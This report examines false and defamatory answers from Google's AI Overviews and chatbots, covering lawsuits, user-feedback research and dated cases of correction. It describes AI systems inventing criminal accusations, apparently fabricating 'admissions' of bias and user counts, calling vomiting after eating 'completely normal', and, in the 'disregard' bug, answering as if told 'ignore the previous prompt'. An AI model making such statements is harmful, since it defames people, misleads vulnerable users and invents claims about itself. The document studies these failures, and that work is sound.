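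Other German courts have been more favourable to Google. According to PPC Land, a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that a false Overview could be unlawful, but dismissed the case because the Overview in question was not false. On 1 June 2026, a Berlin court treated Overviews as a search format in a perfume trademark dispute. SKW Schwarz thinks the Berlin and Munich decisions may be compatible, because the Berlin texts stayed close to their sources. If so, direct liability would mostly affect Overviews that go beyond their sources, which editing a web page is least likely to correct.

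### What a complaint proves in American law

In the United States, a complaint often matters because it shows what the company knew. A public figure who sues for defamation must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. Private plaintiffs usually need to prove only negligence.

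Actual malice is hard to apply to AI answers because nobody at the company normally reads them before users do. But if the responsible employees learn from a complaint that a claim is false, and the system keeps making it, the plaintiff can argue that those employees knowingly let it continue.

The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI over a false ChatGPT answer. A Georgia court rejected his claim in May 2025, partly because he hadn't shown that anyone at OpenAI could have known the answer would probably be false. The journalist who received the answer also hadn't believed it.

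This gives companies mixed incentives. A clear complaint makes it riskier to leave a false answer in place, which should encourage repairs. But admitting that the complaint is right may help the plaintiff later. That could be one reason Google's replies are so vague, although a simpler explanation is that it receives too many complaints to answer individually.

### Starbuck's complaints, 2023 to 2025

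The activist and filmmaker Robby Starbuck says he complained to Google for almost two years before suing it in Delaware in October 2025. The account below is his, as summarised by the judge, Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Adams accepted it as true only to decide whether to dismiss the case.

In December 2023 Starbuck found that Bard, Google's chatbot, was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. On 13 December he posted about this on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and asked for a correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and the two exchanged emails. In February 2024 Google merged Bard into Gemini. Starbuck posted again on 22 February, this time also tagging a senior director in Google's AI divisions, who then began following him on X. Two days later, the employee he had exchanged emails with wrote that she had tried to help him without success and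 had resigned the day before.

The record is vague about the next 17 months. Google's legal department then received letters from Starbuck dated 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 false outputs after that, from 14 August to 17 October. They include invented sexual assault accusations and criminal convictions, and a claim that he took part in the riot at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Google doesn't argue that any of them are true.

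The riot claim appears four times in the list, on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August, but many of the other accusations were new. Correcting them one at a time would have achieved little if the models kept generating more. Google would have needed to stop its models from generating false accusations about Starbuck altogether, or perhaps from answering questions about him.

His case is weaker evidence about search because it concerns chatbots and models, including Bard, Gemini and Gemma, more than AI Overviews. Adams generally calls them all "Google AI". The letters aren't in the court file, so Adams didn't know which false statements they identified. The letters predate all 22 outputs, so they could have warned Google about those claims only if its models had made them earlier.

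Google could hardly have retrained a model in the two days between the second letter and the first listed output. The false accusations that were still appearing in October are harder to excuse, provided the letters described the problem clearly.

Some of Starbuck's other evidence comes from the AI itself. He says its answers included admissions that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people like him. Google pointed out that he was asking the court to believe an AI that he accused of constantly making things up. This is a good objection, since a chatbot wouldn't normally have access to such figures and may have invented them. But at this stage, Delaware law requires only that a claim be possible, and Adams wouldn't rule it out.

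Google argued that Starbuck hadn't identified who received the false statements, that its products carry warnings about accuracy, and that he hadn't shown actual malice. It criticised the lack of detail about the letters and noted that they had gone to its legal department, which isn't necessarily responsible for what the AI produces. It also said he should have explained how Google could have fixed the problem.

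Adams rejected these arguments on 24 July 2026, mostly because they depended on evidence the court didn't yet have. The ruling lets the case proceed but doesn't establish that Google ignored Starbuck or acted with malice. Google's argument about a possible fix still needs an answer, because if Google had no reliable way to stop its models from generating false accusations about a particular person, a better system for handling reports wouldn't have helped Starbuck much.

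### Keene and the alleged apology

James Keene's lawsuit in Illinois directly involves AI Overviews. Keene is an author whose story became the television series *Black Bird*. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 Google told users he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. He says that he complained on 27 and 31 May and again after 27 June, and that Google privately apologised and blamed an unknown error by its AI.

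Keene alleges that on 15 June 2026, more than a year after his first complaint, an Overview again described him as serving a life sentence. He also objects to an Overview from 27 September that described him as a former drug-dealing "kingpin", and to one from the next day that mentioned a weapons conviction. He denies both claims. They are less extreme than the claim about three murders, so the answers may have improved while remaining wrong.

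If Keene's account is accurate, this is probably the critics' best example, because Google acknowledged the error and still showed part of it again a year later. But no court has tested his account, including the apology. In September 2026 a judge let part of the case proceed, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October. Because the court treats him as a limited public figure, he will have to prove actual malice.

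Google has argued that its disclaimers protect it. *Google* (2026), by the legal news service Mealey's, describes a January 2026 brief, apparently from this case, in which the company said that ordinary users wouldn't believe Overviews convey facts. That argument is hard to reconcile with Google's claim elsewhere that it shows Overviews only when it has high confidence in their quality.

### A solar company and a fiddler

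Private businesses can have stronger cases, especially if they can show they lost money. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Minnesota, says Google's Overviews showed users a false claim that the state attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land reports that company executives found the claim on 2 September 2024. Google cited four sources, none of which mentioned Wolf River. One was a press release about the attorney general's lawsuits against other solar companies.

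Different searches produced different versions of the story. In one, the attorney general sued in 2022, and in another, in March 2024. A search with the word "settlement" produced a claim about court judgments and money returned to customers. Google's autocomplete suggested several of these searches, as it had suggested "Betrugsmasche" in Munich. If a repair had covered only one phrasing, users could still easily have gotten another false answer by wording the search differently.

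The company says customers cancelled specific contracts worth about $388,000 because of the false claims, and that its total losses were far higher. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the claims were untrue. So telling customers the truth doesn't always make up for leaving the answer uncorrected.

Wolf River sued Google in March 2025. Google said that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it had "acted quickly to fix it" after learning of the problem. But on 11 November, a search for "wolf river electric complaint" still produced the claim that Wolf River was facing a lawsuit from the attorney general.

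Both reports could be true. Google may have repaired the answers it knew about but missed this phrasing, or the claim may have gone away and come back. News coverage of the case could have contributed, because many more web pages now mentioned Wolf River, a lawsuit and the attorney general together. There's no evidence that this happened, but a model that had already mixed up several solar companies could plausibly repeat the false claim after drawing on such articles. Nobody seems to have run the same range of searches before and after Google's repair, which would have been a proper test.

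The court has not decided whether Google is liable. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) reports that a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had waited too long to move it to federal court.

According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, a First Nation cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac in December 2025 after seeing a Google AI Overview that falsely called him a convicted sex offender. The First Nation later apologised publicly. Google told the press that Overviews are "dynamic and frequently changing", and repeated its usual statement that it uses such mistakes to improve its systems. The false summary no longer appears.

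MacIsaac sued in Ontario in February 2026, seeking at least $1.5 million. He alleges that Google never contacted him, apologised or issued a retraction. No court has tested these claims. His case seems to be a success if the only aim is to change the answer, and press attention may have helped.

Changing a false AI Overview may not be enough, because people who read the old version have no way of knowing it was false unless they happen to search Google again. A newspaper that prints a false accusation, by contrast, can publish a correction where its readers might see it.

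### How much weight the cases can bear

In four of the cases, someone recorded a false answer after Google had received a complaint:

| Case | First dated notice to Google | Latest dated false answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Munich publishers | 2 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | 8 days |
| Wolf River Electric | 14 March 2025, when it served the lawsuit | 11 November 2025 | 8 months |
| Keene | 27 May 2025 | 28 September 2026 | 16 months |
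| Starbuck | 13 December 2023 | 17 October 2025 | 22 months |

The longer gaps look very bad for Google, but they don't mean it showed the same false answer throughout. Starbuck first complained about a different chatbot and a different accusation, and the last Overview on Keene's list didn't repeat the claim about murders.

A plaintiff may also search far more persistently than anyone else. If a repair lowers the chance of a false answer from 100% to 1% per search, someone who searches 300 times still has about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so a single screenshot can't show whether the repair made a large improvement or none. But even a 1% chance matters to a business if the person who sees the false answer is about to sign a $150,000 contract.

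A more serious problem is that people whose complaints succeed rarely sue. Suppose that one in 100 people whose complaints fail goes to court. Five lawsuits would then suggest about 500 failures, but that could be 500 out of 1,000 complaints, which would mean the complaint system barely works, or 500 out of 10,000, which would mean it works fairly well. Google doesn't publish the numbers needed to tell which is right.

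Settlements hide some cases too. Nina Brown, a media law professor quoted by PPC Land, expects companies to settle when they are vulnerable. Meta settled with Starbuck in August 2025 over false claims by its chatbot, and took him on as an adviser. That agreement became public, but if a company settles before anyone files a lawsuit, outsiders might never hear of the complaint or learn whether the answer changed.

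Many failures also never appear in court files. Most people can't afford to sue, and some would rather not draw attention to a false accusation against them. Many errors, such as those in the health Overviews that the Guardian investigated, don't defame anyone, so there may be no obvious plaintiff. The number of lawsuits is therefore a poor guide to how often reports fail.

The cases support a narrower criticism. The Munich publishers didn't get a prompt correction even after a lawyer's letter, and Google apparently hadn't done the simple check that would have revealed the problem. The American cases suggest that such failures can last much longer, but the evidence needs to be better. Starbuck's case could provide some if it reaches discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents. Google might then have to disclose who read his complaints, what they tried to change, and whether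 it worked.

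## Whether users notice errors and report them

Most people who use a search engine ask because they don't know the answer, unlike someone who sues over a false accusation, who already knows that it is false. A reporting system can correct an error only if a user doubts the answer, finds out what is wrong with it, and takes the trouble to tell Google.

### How often people check

Browsing records give the best idea of what people do with an AI Overview. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses the records of 900 American adults who let an app track their browsing in March 2025. When a results page had an AI summary, they clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They stopped browsing altogether after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and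 16% of visits to pages without one.

People who never open a cited page can't discover that the summary misstates it. Many answers don't need checking, though, and some people may have checked by running another search, which Pew didn't count as a click.

People say they are much more careful than this. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 American adults by Google and the Ad Council Research Institute. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they did it at least sometimes, and 13% said always. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American AI users, and most said they verify answers at least some of the time.

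The surveys and the browsing data don't necessarily conflict. Someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say they "sometimes" check, and the surveys also covered chatbots, which people use for work they submit under their own name. For error reports, though, the share of answers that people check matters more than the share of people who ever check one.

The low rate of checking matters more because people don't seem any more likely to check wrong answers than right ones. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six difficult factual questions and a chatbot that got half of them wrong. A button below the chatbot opened a Google search, and a browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Of the 199 people, 82 consulted sources other than AI on all six questions, and 63 never did. Whether the chatbot was right made no detectable difference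 to whether people checked. That depended mostly on the person, and people who trusted chatbots checked less.

The baseline condition of another experiment, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), gave the same result. But when the software displayed its uncertainty about the answer as a whole, participants reported checking 51% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones with a web search. This modest improvement suggests that companies could help users decide which answers to doubt. The usual notice that AI can make mistakes probably isn't enough. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed the research in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects.

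### Whether they recognise a wrong answer

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), participants answered questions about a video using an AI that sometimes gave false but plausible answers. With long videos, 51.3% of participants accepted the false answers without checking them against the video. Their confidence averaged about 4.5 out of 5 whether or not the AI gave false answers.

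Checking doesn't always expose the error either. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, although those who consulted a second AI were more accurate. One reason may be that the researchers chose wrong answers that were common in search results, so a quick search could easily turn up a page that agreed with the chatbot. The same can happen when an AI Overview has copied an error from the web.

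Participants who called themselves familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. Self-reported familiarity with AI and chatbots helped people catch mistakes more than self-reported familiarity with the topic did.

People who sense a problem often can't say what it is. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), researchers planted errors in a chatbot's responses and let participants request changes. Participants named the error in 38% of the faulty responses and at least suspected a problem in 73%. So in nearly half of the cases where they suspected a problem, they could have reported only that something seemed wrong. They were also reviewing the text closely, which few people do with a search result.

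Users cannot detect some errors by reading the answer. Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, an assessment of AI Overviews and AI Mode by an American children's media charity, describes tests from May to July 2026 on accounts registered to an 11-year-old and a 15-year-old. Both features sometimes recommended an eating disorder helpline that had been disconnected since 2023. A user could notice this from the answer only by calling the number, and by then would have left Google.

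### What happens at the feedback button

Someone who has identified an error still has to find the right place to report it. Academic researchers and eBay studied this step together in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026). They inspected 40 products with generative AI features. Then 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers and lawyers, each graded the feedback tools of three products against 11 criteria, such as whether the button was easy to find. Finally, the researchers built a prototype and watched 13 eBay buyers and sellers use it.

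Eight of the 40 products, including Yelp's AI assistant and Tripadvisor's AI, had no feedback mechanism for their AI features in March 2025. None of the eight was a search engine's answer feature, and Google's AI Overviews had a feedback form, so for search the design of the form matters more than whether there is one.

In the interviews, the researchers asked each participant to imagine a problem, such as a biased or inaccurate response, and show how they would report it to eBay. For an unhelpful answer, participants readily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons. But for a potentially harmful answer, or what they saw as a technical fault, some instead searched the menus for a way to report it, looked for customer support, or wanted to tell the chatbot directly. Some assumed the thumbs only recorded a vote.

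This pattern is bad for a company that relies on a thumbs-down button, because it most needs reports of the most harmful answers. Even lawyers can get confused, as the publishers' lawyers did at first in Munich.

When the forms behind the feedback buttons listed problems to choose from, they always included relevance, accuracy and other aspects of performance. They only sometimes included harm, bias and offensive content, and not always on the first screen. Cooper and Zafiroglu's *Constraining Participation* (2024) similarly concludes that ChatGPT's design encourages simple and frequent feedback about performance.

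Adding more categories doesn't fully solve this. Participants mostly took "unsafe" to mean physically dangerous, and some of the eBay employees found it hard to tell "irrelevant" from "inaccurate". When the text box's label asked for "any other feedback", some participants thought the box was only for problems missing from the list. Someone who had already ticked "inaccurate" might therefore leave it empty, although it is the only place to say which fact is wrong.

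Frik and colleagues recommend keeping the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, labelling them "Share feedback", and adding a separate "Report a problem" option for serious cases. This seems sensible, but they didn't test whether it produces more or better reports. Their 13 participants, all aged 36 or over, reported imaginary problems at an interviewer's request. The interviews can show where people look for a button, but not how many would look for one without being asked. The paper also doesn't give the number of participants who passed over the thumbs.

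eBay was also closely involved. It employs two of the four authors, funded the other two, supplied all the expert evaluators, and edited the manuscript to protect confidential information. The academic authors ran the user tests themselves to reduce the risk of bias. eBay's influence is perhaps more of a concern for the recommendations, some of which it plans to adopt, than for the finding that people overlook buttons.

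### How many people press it

Google hasn't published how often people use the thumbs-down on AI Overviews, but it has published a feedback rate for an internal coding assistant. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of conversations between the assistant and 372 Google developers. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. Their own employer made the tool, so they had more reason than most people to help improve it.

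Users of BlenderBot, a public chatbot that Meta launched in 2022, gave feedback more often. According to *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), they gave a thumbs-up to 2.6% of its replies and a thumbs-down to 2.2%. Meta presented BlenderBot as a research project that would learn from its users, which may have encouraged them to rate its replies.

The BlenderBot data also allow a rough estimate of the share of bad replies that users flagged. Paid reviewers read 6,207 replies that had received no feedback and judged that 17.5% were not good. If this sample was typical of all 2.6 million replies without feedback, about 460,000 bad replies went unreported. Users gave about 60,000 thumbs-downs. Even if all of them were deserved, users flagged only about one bad reply in nine.

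Many of those replies made no sense or ignored what the user had said, which is obvious to anyone in the conversation. The share is probably lower for a wrong date in an AI Overview, which is harder to spot.

People can give feedback far more often when they are asked for it. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a trial in which participants were asked for feedback on each analysis they completed, and made 96 submissions for 111 conversations. So the low rates elsewhere probably have more to do with motivation than ability. Nam and colleagues attribute them to users having no reason to interrupt their work. Some of the eBay users also doubted that anyone would read their feedback or fix the problem, and Google's silence after a report does little to ease such doubts.

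### Whose reports, and about what

The people who send feedback aren't a random sample. Only 31% of BlenderBot's users ever gave any. People who distrust chatbots check more answers, so they presumably find and report more errors, while people who believe every answer report none.

Persistent users also leave more feedback. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a search for comments such as complaints and corrections in a large public collection of chatbot conversations. The average conversation had 2 turns, but those with feedback averaged 5.5. People who type one question into Google and leave are almost absent from this kind of data. Children are probably under-represented too. Common Sense Media reports that 75% of American teens and tweens use AI answers in search, and warns that they may not be able to detect failures in those answers.

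It is harder to tell which errors are over-represented in user reports. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), which covers an earlier period, users marked between 1.1% and 1.5% of replies as off topic and a similar share as nonsensical or incorrect, but at most 0.16% as rude or inappropriate. People may under-report offensive replies, or the chatbot may rarely have been offensive. The form also put "nonsensical" and "incorrect" in one category, so the results don't distinguish gibberish from believable mistakes.

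The experiments on noticing are a better guide, and they suggest that users are more likely to report errors that look wrong, such as advice to put glue on pizza, than plausible ones. Kelley and colleagues raise the same concern. In their survey, 11% of respondents said they check an answer when it looks suspicious or contradicts what they know, which is unlikely to catch plausible errors. Omissions may be even harder to notice.

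### From a million wrong answers to 600 usable reports

An example shows how quickly the losses add up. All the numbers in it are invented:

| Step | Share that gets through | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Google shows a wrong answer | | 1,000,000 |
| The user notices | 20% | 200,000 |
| The user reports it | 1% | 2,000 |
| The report is specific enough to act on | 30% | 600 |

Because the shares multiply, doubling any of them doubles the number of usable reports, but some have more room to grow than others. Google would have 2,000 usable reports if every report were specific, 3,000 if users noticed every error, and 60,000 if everyone who noticed an error reported it. Raising the reporting share could therefore add the most usable reports, and this would still be true if the share were 10% instead of 1%.

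The share of errors that users notice matters most for which kinds of errors get reported. Suppose that half of the million errors are obvious and users notice 39% of them, while the other half are subtle and users notice 1%. The average is still 20%, but 585 of the 600 usable reports are about obvious errors and only 15 are about subtle ones. If a better button made people ten times as likely to report the errors they notice, these numbers would rise to 5,850 and 150. Google would know much more about its obvious errors, but subtle ones would still make up only 2.5% of its usable reports.

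### Whether a few reports are enough

Companies can reply that they don't need a report for every wrong answer, since a few reports may be enough to reveal a fault behind many errors, which one repair can fix.

This reply is strong for obvious errors. With the invented numbers above, each time Google shows an obvious error, there is about a 0.12% chance of a usable report. By the same arithmetic used for testing before launch, Google would have a 95% chance of receiving at least one such report after showing answers with that fault about 2,600 times, which could take very little time at Google's scale. For a subtle error, the chance per showing is 0.003%, and Google would have to show it about 100,000 times to have the same 95% chance. Many false answers about a small business or an obscure museum will never be shown that often.

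The companies also argue that they can learn from implicit feedback, which they infer from behaviour. The evidence for this is quite encouraging. When Nam and colleagues had a language model look for satisfaction or frustration in developers' follow-up messages, it found some in about 8% of turns, 13 times as many as had a thumbs rating. In a sample that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the model was right about 75% of the time overall and 85% for negative comments. Complaints like "this doesn't work" can lead engineers to failures that nobody reported with the thumbs buttons.

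However, this method works only if the user sends a follow-up message. A third of the developers' conversations had only one prompt, so the researchers couldn't score them, and that share is probably higher in ordinary search. Google may now have more follow-ups to analyze, since it added a box for follow-up questions below every AI Overview in May 2026. It can also look at whether people rephrase a query or click on other results.

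None of this helps much when the user is satisfied with a false answer. Suppose one person reads the wrong opening year for Bob Marley's museum in an Overview, and another reads the right one. Both believe what they read and close the browser. If Google took a quick exit as a sign of success, it would count the error as a good answer.

Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a user can be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which people choosing a car with an AI search tool found the experience more satisfying even when their decisions were less accurate.

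Sometimes an answer is harmful because it is reassuring. During a series of searches about weight loss and body image, a Common Sense Media tester wrote about feeling better after vomiting. The Overview responded that this was "completely normal". A teenager with an eating disorder might be grateful for that answer and would have no reason to rephrase the question or press the thumbs-down button.

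In other cases, a wrong answer harms someone other than the person who believes it. The customers who cancelled contracts with Wolf River Electric thought they had received useful information, so their behaviour gave Google no reason to suspect an error.

To find errors like these, Google has to check answers that nobody has complained about. It could take a random sample and compare each answer with its sources, as Xu and colleagues did. It could also have health experts review the answers about health. These checks would also show which kinds of error users tend to miss.

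## Whether the answer changed after a report: public cases with dates

Charities that specialise in one disease can catch errors that most users would miss. In early 2025 the British Liver Trust noticed a misleading AI Overview for "What is the normal range for liver blood tests". Later that year, a group of charities included the example in a report to Google. The Guardian wrote about the Overview in January 2026, and it was gone nine days later.

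Few public cases have dates for both the complaint and a later check of the answer. This case has both for two separate complaints about the same error.

### What was wrong with the liver answer

Doctors use liver function tests, a group of blood tests, to diagnose and monitor liver disease. The Overview listed supposedly normal results for these tests. According to the charities' report, Patient Information Forum's *Google AI Search results & the Health Sector*, the numbers were accurate only for adult men, although normal results vary with sex, ethnicity and age. Three of the Overview's references were American and one was Indian. Those countries use different standards, so the figures could differ from British ones by up to a factor of 10, according to the report.

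The charity was also worried that the Overview left out the fact that some people with serious liver disease have normal results, so a reader might feel reassured and skip a follow-up appointment. Readers could also wrongly conclude that they have liver disease, since by the charity's figures 20% of people with results outside the range have a completely healthy liver.

The main fault was missing context. Each number may have been right for some patients, which makes the error hard to report with a thumbs-down, and a company can easily defend it.

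### Nine days or eight months

The report came out of a meeting of 70 health organisations in March 2025. It was finished in May and quoted the liver query word for word. It's unclear when Google received it. *AI models providing health information must operate within a regulatory framework* (Randall, 2026) says the charities presented their evidence to Google in May 2025. Sophie Randall directs the Patient Information Forum, a membership body for people who produce health information. But the forum's own campaign page, *PIF to call for UK-wide framework for safe AI-generated health information*, gives the date as July.

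Even if the later date is correct, Google had the report at least five months before the Guardian's first article, which Patient Safety Learning dates to 2 January 2026. The forum had worked with the newspaper, whose examples included the liver query, advice for people with pancreatic cancer, and a claim that a pap test can detect vaginal cancer.

Google first responded that many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots", but that from what it could see, the Overviews linked to reputable sources and advised people to consult an expert, Search Engine Journal reported. The complaint about screenshots is fair in general, because engineers need to see the whole answer. It's weaker for the liver example, which Google could have looked up by typing in the query from the charities' report.

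On Sunday 11 January the Guardian reported that Google no longer showed Overviews for "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" or "what is the normal range for liver function tests". Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) confirmed this on Tuesday 13 January. Searchers saw short excerpts from ordinary results instead.

Randall says that Google acted only after the Guardian's investigation. The dates fit, since charities had made the same complaint five to eight months earlier without any visible change. But nobody seems to have published checks of the query between the charities' report and the Guardian's article, so the Overview may have improved for a while and then worsened again.

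### What Google left in place

The Guardian also searched for "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range", using the common abbreviation for a liver function test, and both still produced Overviews. According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, Google said it was reviewing these new examples.

A few hours later, TechCrunch, an American technology site, tried the reworded queries and got no Overviews, according to TechBriefly (2026). Google may have suppressed them by then, or they may have happened not to appear when TechCrunch searched. Google may also show different results to American and British users. A few more searches from both countries would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

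Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported the next day that a small change in wording could still bring up a summary. But its example came from the Guardian, so it isn't a second test. Much of the coverage also repeated the Guardian's findings, which makes the evidence look more extensive than it is.

Google had removed the Overview, but TechCrunch could still put the same questions to AI Mode and get a generated answer one click away. No outlet seems to have published what AI Mode said about liver tests, so it may have given the same numbers or a much better answer.

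The Guardian reported that other Overviews it had criticised, on cancer and mental health, were still appearing on 11 January. This is odd because some of those errors sound worse. The Overview on pancreatic cancer contained advice that patients avoid high-fat foods. Pancreatic Cancer UK says it recommends the opposite, since many patients need those foods to keep up their weight and be well enough for treatment. The charities' report had also included that example.

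When the Guardian asked why those Overviews were still up, Google replied that they linked to well-known, reputable sources and included advice on when it was important to see an expert. That doesn't explain the difference very well, since Google had said much the same about many of the newspaper's examples nine days earlier. Google told The Independent that it doesn't comment on individual removals, that it makes "broad improvements" when Overviews miss context, and that it acts under its policies where appropriate. Its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that "in many instances, the information was not inaccurate". That doesn't establish how many instances were inaccurate, or which ones. It also doesn't answer the main complaint about the liver tests, because accurate numbers can still mislead someone who needs different ones.

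The only repair that outsiders could see was the removal of two Overviews. The charities had asked Google to suspend Overviews on all health topics in Britain until it resolved the problems with accuracy and safety. That would have been drastic, because many health Overviews were presumably useful. Search Engine Journal cites an analysis by Ahrefs, a search marketing company, in which 44.1% of medical queries produced one. But Google could have removed many more than two without suspending them all.

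The British Liver Trust called the removal "excellent news" but warned that a differently worded question might still bring up a misleading Overview. In a statement on 29 January, the British Liver Trust (2026) repeated the warning but welcomed "improvements in the AI-generated summaries" rather than their removal. The charity didn't quote any new text, so Google may have brought back a better Overview by then, or the charity may have been describing the removal loosely.

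Laboratories usually print their own reference range beside each result, so a good Overview could have included advice to use that range and ask a doctor what the result meant. Removing the Overview was better than leaving it up, but the excerpts that replaced it could also present a range without enough context.

### The day Google couldn't define "disregard"

Google moved much faster in May 2026, when the error was harmless and funny. On Friday 22 May, a user on X posted that Google had responded to a search for "disregard" as if it were a command to a chatbot. Android Authority got the reply "Understood! I'll ignore the previous prompt and start fresh" (*Google's AI Overviews are so confused*, 2026). The site found similar problems with "ignore", "remember", "forget", "start" and "finished", and adding the word "definition" didn't seem to help.

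Android Authority published its article at 3:08 pm Eastern time and added a statement from Google five minutes later. Google said Overviews were misinterpreting "some action-related queries" and that a fix would roll out soon. The Logical Indian's *Google Fixed The Viral AI Search Bug Fast* says Google began switching off Overviews for "disregard" that afternoon, and that dictionary definitions came back.

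The fault appeared three days after Google announced a big redesign of its search page, but MacRumors' *Searching for 'Disregard' Breaks Google* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the two were unrelated. Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, explained the fault more fully on a podcast in June, which PPC Land summarised. She said Google had been expanding its definitions to many more words and languages, and the AI treated some of the new words as instructions instead of defining them.

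Reid also said that in such cases Google assembles a team, which works out whether the problem is a bug or a wider weakness in quality, and then starts on a fix. She said this bug had been found and fixed. If so, Google used suppression as a stopgap and then repaired the cause, which is probably the best way to combine the two. The date of the repair isn't public, but it was no later than 26 June, when the podcast appeared.

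It helped that anyone could see that "disregard" had a definition and that Google wasn't giving it. Judging the liver answer took clinicians, and Google's clinicians seem to have disagreed with the charities about at least some of the examples. Reid said that medical and financial queries get extra scrutiny before launch because mistakes there can do more harm, but the liver case suggests that errors in those answers aren't always fixed faster after launch.

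Even with a fault this obvious, it was hard to check whether Google had fixed it. Tom's Guide's *Don't search 'disregard'* reports that its writer could never reproduce the fault on a computer. On the writer's phone, "disregard" triggered it but "ignore" and "dismiss" didn't, so someone who searched only for "ignore" on that phone might have concluded that Google had already fixed it.

After the Overview disappeared, people who searched for "disregard" saw news articles about the bug. That was harmless, but a news story that prompts a repair can also become the source of the next false answer. In June 2024, soon after the glue-on-pizza episode, Fortune (2024) reported The Verge's finding that Google was again recommending glue to people who asked how much of it to put on a pizza. This time the Overview cited a Business Insider article about the original mistake. The example makes it a little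 more plausible that coverage of Wolf River Electric's lawsuit also became a source of false answers.

### Two questions about race

In July 2026 users compared Google's AI Overviews for "is it ok to only want a white doctor?" and "is it ok to only want a black doctor?" and found noticeably different answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* (2026) reproduced the results as of 29 July and reported that Google blamed the websites behind the answers. Something Inc., a marketing firm, says Google responded within a day of the comparison spreading on X.

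A fast response isn't a fast repair, though. There's no good public record of whether either answer changed, or when.

It's also hard to say what a correct repair would have been. Researchers have studied whether Black patients do better with Black doctors, so web pages on the two questions may well differ, and faithful Overviews would differ too. Google's explanation could therefore be true. But users were complaining about an apparent double standard, visible only when the two answers were compared, and making each Overview match its sources wouldn't necessarily remove it. Blaming the websites is also less persuasive because the Munich court had held two months earlier that Overviews were Google's own statements.

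A similar problem surfaced in August. According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), a Reddit user found that searching "I'm alone with an African" produced advice to lock the door and call emergency services. Searches about Indians and Pakistanis returned similar warnings, while one about a Brit returned a suggestion to offer tea. The news site Futurism confirmed the finding in its own tests. Google admitted that the results "aren't what they should be" and said it was working on improvements.

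If Google had responded to the doctor complaint by testing many pairs of queries that differed only in race or nationality, it might have found this one first. But the searches were quite different, and three or four weeks is a short time for a broad repair.

### Apple withdraws a whole category

Apple did for news what the charities wanted Google to do for health. Its iPhone software could condense several notifications into one AI-written line. In December 2024, one of these lines made it look as if the BBC had reported that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had shot himself. Mangione had not shot himself. The BBC complained, and published a story about its complaint on 13 December.

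More false summaries followed, including one that named the winner of a darts final before it had been played. On 6 January 2025 Apple said it would label the summaries more clearly, which would not have corrected the errors. On 16 January, 34 days after the BBC's story, it switched off summaries for all news and entertainment apps in a test version of its software. It did the same in the public version on 27 January.

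Apple's news summaries don't answer queries, so they aren't quite comparable to an AI Overview, but their withdrawal is a useful example of suppression on a large scale. The BBC's alerts were accurate, so there was no source to fix, and blocking a few phrases wouldn't have helped because the next false summary would be about different news. Withdrawing the whole category stopped errors that nobody had reported yet, but it also removed every accurate summary. Apple brought the feature back later in 2025 as an option, with a warning.

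### Repairs that didn't make the news

All of these cases involved the press. There doesn't seem to be a well-documented public case in which an ordinary user reported a false AI Overview with the thumbs-down, attracted no publicity, and later saw a correct answer. Such corrections may be rare, or they may go unrecorded, because the user would have little reason to write about one and wouldn't know whether the report caused it.

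The nearest example comes from the charities' report. The MS Society, a British charity for people with multiple sclerosis, found an Overview that apparently presented primary progressive and secondary progressive MS as successive stages of one disease. The two are different diagnoses with different treatments, and one doesn't turn into the other. The charity published a web page answering that specific question, and the Overview was correct after that.

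This source fix was unusual because the charity added a good page instead of changing a bad one. The approach is probably most promising when few existing pages address the question directly. But the charity had noticed the mistake only by chance, and according to the report, finding and correcting errors this way isn't sustainable for organisations with so little time. The report doesn't specify how long the change took or whether anyone tried other wordings.

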